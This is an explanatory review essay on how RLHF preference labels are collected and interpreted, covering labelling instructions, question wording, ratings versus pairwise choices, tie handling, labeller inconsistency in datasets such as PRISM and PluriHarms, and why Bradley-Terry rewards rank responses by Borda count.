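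The paper's title comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used "empty signifier" for a term with no fixed meaning, which can unite different groups because each group gives it its own meaning. Kirk and colleagues think "alignment" works in a similar way. Like the published lists of values for AI, it has broad support until somebody writing a labelling guide has to decide which behaviours matter and whose interpretation of them counts.

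Whether to name a quality and whether to define it are partly independent decisions. OpenAI's early summarisation projects asked a broad question, such as which summary was best, but defined a good summary in detail. Google's LaMDA chatbot project named safety as a goal and defined it by the company's own AI principles. Another dataset treats Reddit upvotes as preferences, with neither a named quality nor a definition. Kirk and colleagues place Anthropic's data among projects that name the qualities but leave their meaning to labellers.

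That placement, like Coyne's, relies heavily on Anthropic's stated aims. The expanded instructions were prescriptive about invented facts and illegal requests. Some of Anthropic's labels may therefore record a worker's own idea of helpfulness, and others how she applied a company rule.

The distinction between prescriptive and descriptive tasks matters most when labellers disagree. Disagreement in a prescriptive task is a sign of carelessness, misunderstanding or an unclear rule, but in a descriptive task it may be what the researchers want to study. Kirk and colleagues point out that Ziegler and colleagues took both positions on a single page, calling the evaluation of summaries subjective while discussing whether averaging more labels could remove the "noise".

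A scoring rule can also hide disagreement before anyone averages the scores. In a separate toxicity test for InstructGPT, a score of 1 out of 2 covered both text that was slightly toxic and text that only some people might consider toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises and a phrase that divides readers could both receive a 1.

### The case for uniform instructions

Prescriptive instructions are often better for safety rules. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot must not help plan a bank robbery. A labeller who prefers the more detailed plan has misapplied the rule, whatever her views about helpfulness. If the company treated her choice as one more value to represent, the strength of the rule would depend on which labellers did the work.

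Narrow rules can also help labellers agree on how to judge a response when they disagree about policy. According to Coyne, DeepMind asked labellers about individual rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". People who disagree about whether a chatbot should give financial advice can still agree that a particular response did so. Developers can then debate the policy openly instead of leaving each labeller to decide it privately.

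Coyne also argues that when labellers only extend a company's judgement, the company remains fully responsible for the result. He thinks companies have a legitimate interest in their products' language, especially its style. But he warns that a few designers would be deciding for everyone else, which he considers a serious problem for high-impact choices.

Detailed rules do not remove every disagreement. Kirk and colleagues describe a Baidu chatbot project that gave labellers precise definitions and still found low agreement among them. Labellers may disagree because they are inattentive or because reasonable people read words in the rule differently, so a developer has to examine the disputed cases before treating the variation as error. Even perfect agreement would show only that labellers applied the rule consistently, not that the rule was a good one.

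### An audit of the resulting data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which values preference datasets contain. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for papers on human values and grouped the results into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned a category to each of 6,501 preferences from Anthropic's data.

Before starting, the five labellers discussed the categories at length and all labelled the same 200 examples. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was itself a prescriptive task, and the result shows that trained people can apply a shared set of value categories consistently, though not that the categories are the right ones.

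Information seeking was the largest category, at 37% of the sample, followed by wisdom and knowledge at 31%. Duty and accountability made up 10%, civility and tolerance 8%, empathy and helpfulness 6%, and well-being and peace 6%. Justice and human or animal rights was the smallest category, at 3%. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of Anthropic's data and to two other datasets, where knowledge and information were again the most common. When people checked 500 of its classifications, they judged 84% correct.

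Obi and colleagues see the small share of social and democratic values as a concern for alignment, but the pattern partly follows from the task. Anthropic had invited workers to ask questions and request help with writing or planning, so a large share of information seeking is unsurprising. Each example also received only one category, although a reply can be both informative and kind. Because empathy and helpfulness share a category, the audit cannot show how often labellers preferred one to the other when the two conflict, as in the career example.

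The largest limitation is that the researchers' totals show which subjects and values appear in the conversations, but not which values labellers favoured. The researchers classified both the chosen and the rejected responses in Anthropic's data, about 169,000 pairs, and for OpenAI's WebGPT data they used the first answer in each pair whether or not labellers had preferred it. Finding the values labellers favoured would require comparing the chosen response with the rejected one in each pair. If justice appeared in only 3% of examples but almost always in the chosen response, a reward model could still learn to favour it strongly.

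## Does the form of the question change the answer?

A developer can change the question while keeping the outputs and instructions the same. For example, the developer might ask the labeller to score each response instead of choosing between two, or ask which response shows better judgement instead of which one the labeller prefers. In ordinary RLHF, the effect of such a change is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the labeller wanted to begin with. If the answers change, the labeller may have formed a different opinion of the responses or expressed the same opinion differently.

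In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving people the goal. Participants learned a simple game, including how many points everything in it was worth, and then compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle moving through it. The researchers varied the labelling task between groups but kept the points the same. They also tested people's understanding of the game and removed those who did badly. Differences between the groups should therefore come mostly from how people turned a known goal into a choice.

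### Counting points or judging decisions

In the game, a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move normally loses one point, a coin gains one, and reaching the destination gains 50 and ends the game. Suppose the van starts six squares from its destination. In one clip, it drives three squares the wrong way and picks up a coin on the last square. In the other, it drives three squares towards the destination.

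RLHF algorithms usually assume that people compare such clips by partial return, favouring the clip with more points. The coin clip scores −2 and the direct clip −3, so partial return favours the coin clip.

The alternative is regret, the number of points the driver has thrown away compared with the best possible play. In a game without chance,

regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

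The best total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. That total is still possible after the direct clip, so its regret is zero. The coin clip leaves the van nine squares away, where the best final total is −2 + 41 = 39, so its regret is 44 − 39 = 5.

Both assumptions use the Bradley-Terry logistic function, but with total points or negative regret in place of the reward. If one point counts as one unit of reward, the partial return assumption predicts that 73% of choices will favour the coin clip, while the regret assumption predicts that fewer than 1% will.

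If the algorithm makes the wrong assumption, it can learn something false about the goal. Suppose a person picks the direct clip and the algorithm assumes she chose by partial return. Both clips contain three moves, and only the rejected clip contains a coin, so the algorithm infers that coins are bad. The person knows that coins are worth a point, but she chose based on where the van was heading.

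People seem to judge paths more by regret than by partial return. When participants got the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", regret predicted about 70% of their choices and partial return about 55%.

### Three changes to the task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit one assumption or the other more closely. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's points or its regret beside it, without telling anyone to use the number. This experiment is only a proof of concept, because real developers don't know the reward and so couldn't display these numbers. In another, they used practice and feedback to teach people to calculate one of the two quantities and judge clips by it.

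The third experiment changed only the question. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return. Another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret. A control group saw the neutral question.

The table shows the share of choices that matched each assumption, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

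| Change to the task | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Train people, then use the same game | 10 | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Train people, then use a different game | 10 | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

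Displaying the number and training people in the same game both had the intended effect for both assumptions (p < 0.01 in each case). Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return (p = 0.016). The decision-making question, which was meant to push people towards regret, made no detectable difference (p = 0.71). The paper's overview lists this change as a slight improvement in accuracy, but the detailed figures show a slight fall. People already leaned towards regret under the neutral question, so a new wording had less room to push them further.

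The trained groups also saw a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training. Training for regret didn't carry over to a second, space-themed game. The researchers suspect fatigue, and people who had learned to calculate regret did report more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up points.

A follow-up experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place on the map. A good decision could now end badly by chance, so the researchers separated regret, which is based on the quality of the decision, from a third assumption based on where the van ended up. They wrote a question for each and gave each version to ten people. Neither question moved choices significantly towards its own target. The question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, "Which path do you prefer to start with?",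 instead moved choices significantly towards regret. The researchers had chosen the wordings in the original experiment by voting among themselves, and these results suggest that a designer's intuition is a poor guide to how labellers will read a question.

The experiment on wording is good evidence that wording can matter when the goal is fixed, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants, mostly to make sure that the rest understood the game, leaving 27. They also treated each choice as a separate observation in their statistical tests, although every person made about 50 choices. Nine people with unusual habits could therefore produce a difference that looks more certain than it is.

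### Effects on the learned reward

To test whether the new labels were more useful, the researchers fitted reward functions to batches of them and worked out the best way to play under each function. They counted how often this produced near-optimal play, which they defined as play that achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves.

Displaying the numbers generally helped, as did both new questions in the game without tunnels, but the researchers judged this by comparing curves, without a significance test. The decision-making question appeared to improve the learned reward even though it hadn't made people's choices fit regret measurably better. The choices may have shifted too little for the tests to detect, or the improvement may be due to chance.

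Training people to follow partial return made their labels fit the algorithm's assumption much better, but the labels still lacked information the algorithm needed, and it learned poor rewards from them. Most of the clips were three moves long. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one, because adding the same number of points to every move changes both totals equally. In the full game, a van that earns points by moving would score best by never arriving. The learned rewards improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early.

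### Should people fit the algorithm?

When people's answers don't match what an algorithm assumes, most researchers try to change the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose changing how people answer instead, for two reasons. Every mathematical model of human choice will miss some of people's quirks, so some mismatch will remain. Even a perfect model might be too complicated to use, and a developer may then prefer labels that fit a simpler one.

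Training labellers to follow a rule is reasonable when everyone accepts the goal and only the method of reporting is in question, but it is more troubling when the goal is itself a matter of values. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants who had learned to follow partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. Many of them were applying a rule they only partly believed in. In the game, the researchers could check the results against the real points. A company that trained its labellers to judge sympathy by a formula would have no such check, so it couldn't tell whether it had clarified their values or replaced them.

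The findings may also not carry over to chatbots because, as the researchers acknowledge, most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step. If the task ends with the response, there are no later steps to consider, so partial return and regret predict the same choice. In longer conversations, they would again predict different choices. In the career example, a model might reply by asking what had happened at work. The question doesn't help the user yet, so a labeller asked to judge immediate outcomes might reject it, while one asked to judge decision-making might prefer it.

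A labeller comparing career advice also has no list of how many points sympathy is worth. The game shows that a question can affect how people express a goal they already have, but it can't show what happens when they are still working out what they want.

### Scores and choices

The best-known comparison of formats for language models is older and had no known goal to check the answers against. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Some workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, while others compared two responses and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4, and checked whether the two formats gave the same result for each of 500 pairs.

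Answers to the two forms of question disagreed on nearly 60% of the pairs. The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI labeller GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its tables reverse the two figures.

The headline figure overstates the conflict because it includes every pair that was a tie in one format only. These pairs account for about 45 percentage points, while only 14% of all pairs had opposite winners in the two formats. Most responses scored above 4, so two decent answers could easily get the same rating even if workers who saw them together could pick a winner.

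Still, this is a high rate of conflict. When both formats produced a winner for a pair, the winners differed about a third of the time. The formats agreed on 41% of all pairs, compared with the 33% expected from the shares of ties and choices alone if the formats were unrelated.

Format may not be the main cause, however. Different workers gave the ratings and the choices, so the result mixes the effect of the question's form with ordinary disagreement between people. That disagreement was large even among workers using the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others and found an agreement score of 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. A second group of workers answering in the same format as the first would have been a better baseline.

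The AI results avoid this difficulty because the same model answered in both formats. Its answers also differed between formats on 58% of pairs, but it reversed its choice on only 9% of pairs. The other disagreements involved ties.

The researchers asked some workers to explain their answers. In one case, workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down heavily for being dense and not following the instructions. Seeing an alternative can make some qualities more noticeable. Ratings and comparisons also conflicted more often when the responses were close in quality, so the format probably matters least when one answer is plainly better.

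### Each format as its own judge

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. For each new prompt, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and the researchers kept the one each reward model scored highest. They compared these responses with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 prompts.

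When people chose between responses side by side, a random Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The win rate rose to 39.2% when the ratings-based reward model was used to select the response, and to 45.1% with the choice-based model. When people instead rated the responses separately, the gain was larger with the ratings-based model, at 5 points compared with 4.3 for the choice-based one.

Each reward model therefore looked better under the format that had produced its training labels, but the evidence is stronger for the choice-based model. It led by almost six points in side-by-side judgements. The ratings-based model led by 0.7 points in the ratings test, which is too small to mean much with 553 prompts. A cautious reading is that training on choices helped when people judged by choosing, but not when they gave ratings.

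The two reward models also differed in their fitting method, because each format needs its own, and in their data, because the researchers discarded all ties before fitting the choice-based model. They report that the pattern remained when they converted the ratings into choices before training, which makes the fitting method a less likely explanation. A developer who trains and tests a chatbot with side-by-side choices could be partly measuring how well it suits that format, while real users usually see one response at a time.

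### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave both tasks to the same people, which removed the largest weakness in the earlier comparison. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness task and half from red-teaming. Their 33 labellers, recruited through a graduate computer science course, rated each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, the labellers chose between the two responses in each pair or said they had no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

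The same person's answers in the two formats matched for 60% of the pairs, counting ties as answers. In 12% of cases, the person picked opposite responses in the two formats. Two different people who both compared the responses side by side gave the same answer 59% of the time, about as often as one person's answers matched across formats.

Nobody repeated the same task in the same format, so some of this inconsistency may come from forgetfulness or carelessness. But the labellers also tended to disagree on different items in each format, which a few difficult pairs would not easily explain. Dsouza and Kovatchev marked the items on which two labellers differed most in each format, and the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. A developer who removes contested items to clean the data, or keeps them as a record of diverging values, would therefore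 be working with mostly different items depending on the format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no support for the usual view that people compare responses more reliably than they score them. Agreement between labellers, measured with weighted kappa (where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. This result comes from one group of students who had a short training session. It also doesn't show that the two formats are interchangeable, and the researchers think the formats may measure different aspects of quality, or different things altogether. Combining the two sets of labels didn't settle the contested cases.

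### Ties, forced choices and order

In the same study, 20% of the side-by-side answers were "no preference". In Bansal and colleagues' human data, 31% of the comparisons ended in a tie. A developer has to decide what to do with these answers, and the decision changes the reward.

Suppose 100 labellers compare the brisk and the sympathetic career advice. Forty-two prefer the brisk list, 28 prefer sympathy and 30 see no difference. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the brisk list a different lead for each way of handling the 30:

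| Treatment of the 30 ties | Share for the brisk list | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard them | 60% | 0.41 |
| Count each as half a vote for either side | 57% | 0.28 |
| Force a choice, and all 30 pick the brisk list because it comes first | 72% | 0.94 |

Discarding ties makes the labellers look more decided than they are. The last row is an extreme case, but it shows how a forced choice can turn indifference into an apparent preference. If software shows the responses in random order, people who always pick the first one will split about evenly, and the gap returns to roughly 0.28. Randomising removes the bias towards the first response but still hides that 30 people had no preference.

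The order of the responses can have a large effect on AI labellers. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair of responses twice, swapping the order the second time, and told it to pick one each time. Its choice changed with the order for 47% of the pairs, which they recorded as ties. The model is several generations old, so this figure is weak evidence about current AI labellers, but the same check is easy to run on any model.

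The evidence on people in these studies is weaker. Dsouza and Kovatchev's labellers chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The researchers concluded that the first responses were better, because the same people had also rated them higher when they saw each response on its own. Swapping the order for half the labellers would have directly tested whether they were biased towards whichever response came first.

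### Labellers who know they are training an AI

People may also answer differently because they know what their answers are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither player gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs money.

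The researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU, their university. The sums were between $1 and $6. Participants who were told that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this left them with less money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything.

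Treiman and colleagues interpret this as people changing their behaviour to teach an AI the habits they want it to have. The motive is less certain than the change in behaviour because, as Kool points out in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask participants about their reasons. The experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair.

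The ultimatum game also differs from RLHF because the AI in the game was supposed to learn from what people did with their own money, while RLHF labellers give their judgements directly. But RLHF labellers usually know that they are training an AI, so a similar shift could affect ordinary preference labels without anyone noticing. The labeller in the career example might want a brisk list for herself but still choose the sympathetic response because she thinks a chatbot should be kind to people in trouble.

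Whether her choice is a distortion depends on what the developer wanted to learn. Her choice would mislead a developer who wanted to predict which response users like. If the labellers have authority, in Coyne's sense, to decide how the chatbot should behave, her view of what it ought to do is the right answer. She can't tell from a question such as "Which response is better?" which of the two the developer wants.

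## Do the labels record values that people hold?

Researchers who study instructions and question formats mostly assume that the labeller has a view, and examine how well the task records it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people can rate a response without having any preference about it, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine preferences.

The argument comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their first answers on several issues did little to predict their second. Many seemed to be answering without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem. People often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever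 the question brings to mind. For example, "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, although they mean the same thing.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No view about the response | Very different scores for the same uncontroversial content | Exclude it or give it less weight |
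| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | Different scores when the wording or context changes | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, misuse of the scale or inattention | Scores that make no sense, such as a high one for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

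A constructed preference still contains some information because, unlike a non-attitude, it reflects a tendency to choose one response over another. If a labeller would choose the brisk career advice 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably train on that preference.

They propose telling the types apart by testing consistency. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the responses, or ask about several items that involve the same value.

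These tests don't show how a labeller understood the question. Suppose one labeller reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive". The first picks the brisk list today, next month and in either order, and the second picks the sympathetic response just as reliably. Both pass every test, and their labels look like a clash of values, even though they might agree completely about which response is more informative and which is more supportive. Giving each of them a personalised model would then be the wrong remedy, because the problem is the wording of the question. To detect this problem, the developer would have to interview labellers about how they read "helpful", or test statistically whether the word works differently for different groups.

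### The same response, scored twice

Ordinary preference datasets rarely show the same response to the same person twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and score the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number.

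Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures how similar texts are in meaning to find 683 pairs of nearly identical texts that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, which the researchers counted as inconsistent. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, a participant typed "Hello", got a polite offer of help, and scored that same reply 10, 50 and 100. Another participant gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. The measurement artifacts included a score of 91 for a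 response that only repeated the prompt.

The classification depends heavily on judgement. Coding a conflict meant judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Greetings and thanks failed this test, so all 18 conflicts over such exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 over subjective, value-laden or creative material were. The coding rules made this pattern very likely, although Ghafouri and colleagues see it as support for their categories. Only four of the 44 conflicts involved value-laden content, the area that most concerns them. All 44 were selected because their scores conflicted, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

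It is also doubtful that most of these scores came from "different occasions", as the researchers describe them. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model together. Several of the repeated prompts, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", make sense only in the middle of a conversation. Most likely, the model produced the same text twice in one turn and the participant scored the two copies within moments of each other, perhaps assuming that they had to differ. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might come from a slider left in the middle. The greeting is stronger evidence, because three scores for one model must have come from at least two turns.

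Another PRISM figure needs similar care. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which fits poorly with the overall 20%. In an appendix, they use the same similarity threshold but count 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four opening responses each, which gives at most about 48,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The larger count may therefore consist mainly of such pairs, and people have good reason to score different responses differently.

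### Similar requests, scored for harm

The second dataset contains requests without responses. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written the prompts at graded levels of harm, and the researchers selected many borderline cases.

No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues matched similar ones, using a looser threshold than for PRISM. This gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of scores, of which 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs of prompts, the researchers judged one prompt to be worse than the other. Their second analysis implies that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the labeller gave the worse prompt the higher score, as expected. These cases count as inconsistent in the first analysis but consistent in the second. In the second, stricter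 analysis, the researchers found serious inconsistencies in 78 of the 673 pairs of scores (11.6%).

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are more informative. On these, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the best-known case, one labeller gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

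Across all labellers, the first reactor prompt averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7. Either the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, or they didn't consider the requests equivalent. A pair about finding security flaws in an app gives clearer evidence of instability. Its two prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, with the differences largely cancelling out across the group. However, there were only three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, and one researcher chose them.

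### Removing the inconsistent labellers

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent labellers flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency with a different method here. For each labeller and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance in random groups of her scores

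A ratio near 1 means that a labeller's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but careful judgement can produce the same result. Suppose a labeller gives five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a safety question to a dangerous request. If her scores for unrelated prompts are equally spread out, her ratio is about 1. Another labeller gives every self-harm prompt about 90 and every prompt on a milder theme about 20, so her ratio is close to 0. She counts as more consistent, although she may be reacting only to the topic. This is a serious concern for PluriHarms because its prompts vary in severity by design.

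The 18.6% figure is also hard to reproduce from the details. The researchers divided the labellers at the median inconsistency, repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from everyone, removing the less consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and removing the more consistent half flipped 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons.

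The less consistent half also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But if the ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish between requests, the filter could remove the legitimate view that many borderline requests are acceptable. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal labellers tended to give lower harm scores, although personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no link between such traits and inconsistency, so demographic checks would probably not show whether the filter had removed a viewpoint. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

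### Noise, averages and inattention

One objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable labellers, for example by estimating each person's error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies but argue that the four types need different remedies. Adjusting the labels will not help if labellers misunderstood the question. They also reply that ordinary noise models handle a bias towards permissiveness poorly, but this argument is weaker because a model can also estimate how lenient each labeller is.

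Another objection is that errors average out in a large dataset, and averages can be stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability was 0.975 when the adverts had labels and 0.966 when they did not.

Stable averages can still be misleading. Suppose 100 people compare the two kinds of career advice and 60 of them have a preference, 36 for the brisk list and 24 for the sympathetic response. If the other 40 split evenly, the brisk list gets 56 votes, and the Bradley-Terry reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24. If 30 of those 40 choose the sympathetic response because it is longer and the other 10 choose the brisk list, the sympathetic response wins by 54 votes to 46. Sampling 10,000 people with the same habits would make the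 estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

The inconsistencies may reflect labellers' inattention, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. But an attention check shows only that someone was reading at that point, and the variation by content in PRISM relies on the researchers' own coding. A person with no view about a greeting can give the same scores as a person who has stopped reading. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what labellers were thinking.

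### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a deliberate repeat test, which avoids the doubts about timing in PRISM. The researchers took queries from people's own ChatGPT histories and generated two responses to each, one with access to personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

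Although these people were judging answers to their own questions, they did not repeat about a third of their preferences. Some of those preferences may have become ties, since "about the same" was an option, and some people's circumstances may have changed.

The 68% figure fits two very different explanations. Ignoring ties, if a person picks her favoured response with probability p each time, she gives the same answer twice with probability

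p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68% when p is 0.8. On this account, everyone has a moderate preference. But the rate would also be 68% if people had firm views on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, because 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Asking a third time wouldn't help, since both accounts predict three matching answers for 52% of pairs. A fourth round would separate them only slightly, at 41% and 44%. Repetition shows that answers are unstable much more easily than it shows why.

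A basic check of whether labellers answer consistently is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Instability also seems to depend on what labellers are asked to judge. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that labellers gave stable scores when they judged the similarity of two responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Similarity is easier to define than quality, so this result fits the claim by Ghafouri and colleagues that labels are more trustworthy when people share an understanding of what they are judging.

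### Stated priorities and actual ratings

People's general statements about AI look more stable than their individual choices. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 returning PRISM participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. Seeing the old answer probably encouraged some of them to endorse it. Even a stable principle may not determine how someone rates a particular response.

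*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested that link with data from 1,396 PRISM participants. Before using the chatbots, the participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores the same people later gave to 29,347 opening responses. They measured 12 features of each response, seven chosen to match the stated qualities and five that the survey hadn't asked about.

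Length, which wasn't in the survey, had the strongest association with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the other features and the model that wrote it. The difference was 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and almost zero for cautious language. PRISM had told its models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so the preference for longer answers may not extend to much longer text.

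The participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, so they may have used length as a cue to those qualities rather than valuing it for itself. A reward model trained on their ratings could learn to reward length instead. The usual consistency tests might not catch this, because someone who always rates longer answers higher is consistent.

Whether people's ratings matched their stated priorities depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. Their text measure for factuality was the presence of numbers and names, and participants who said factuality mattered to them didn't reliably favour responses with more of these. Across the seven qualities, the average link between priorities and text measures was close to zero. But people who gave a quality more importance tended to favour models that *other participants* had rated highly on it. Some of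 the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they reward may therefore come from crude measures of qualities such as factuality or helpfulness.

Participants' concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave to length better than their abstract priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The software that detected these requests missed most of them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length, and these differences appeared stable. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's preference accurately.

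## What does one reward function learn when people disagree?

Even if every label records a settled view, the developer still has to fit one reward function to people who want different things. PRISM participants, for example, differed in how much they liked long responses, and those preferences seemed settled.

Suppose the earlier request for advice on stress has a third candidate response besides the practical and empathetic ones, a bland paragraph that offers little practical help or empathy. 60% of labellers rank the practical response first, the empathetic one second and the bland one last. The other 40% rank the empathetic response first, the bland one second and the practical one last, perhaps because a list of tips feels dismissive to someone in distress. If the developer has unlimited labels and shows every pair equally often, the fitted reward is highest for the empathetic response,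 even though the practical one would win a vote against either of the others by 60% to 40%.

### The Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context affects the labels, such as which of the two groups a labeller belongs to in the stress example, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average chance that a response beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

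| Response | Beats practical | Beats empathetic | Beats bland | Borda count | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Empathetic | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Bland | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The proof is short. Write p(a, b) for the share of labellers who prefer a to b. A small increase in r(a) changes the average loss in proportion to the sum, over the other responses b, of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b). At the lowest loss this sum is zero for every response, so

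average of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over b = average of p(a, b) over b

The right side is a's Borda count. The left side is the average win rate that the reward function predicts for a, and it rises as r(a) rises. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward. (Strictly, both averages should include a's comparison with itself, counted as a tie, so that the same increasing function applies to every response.)

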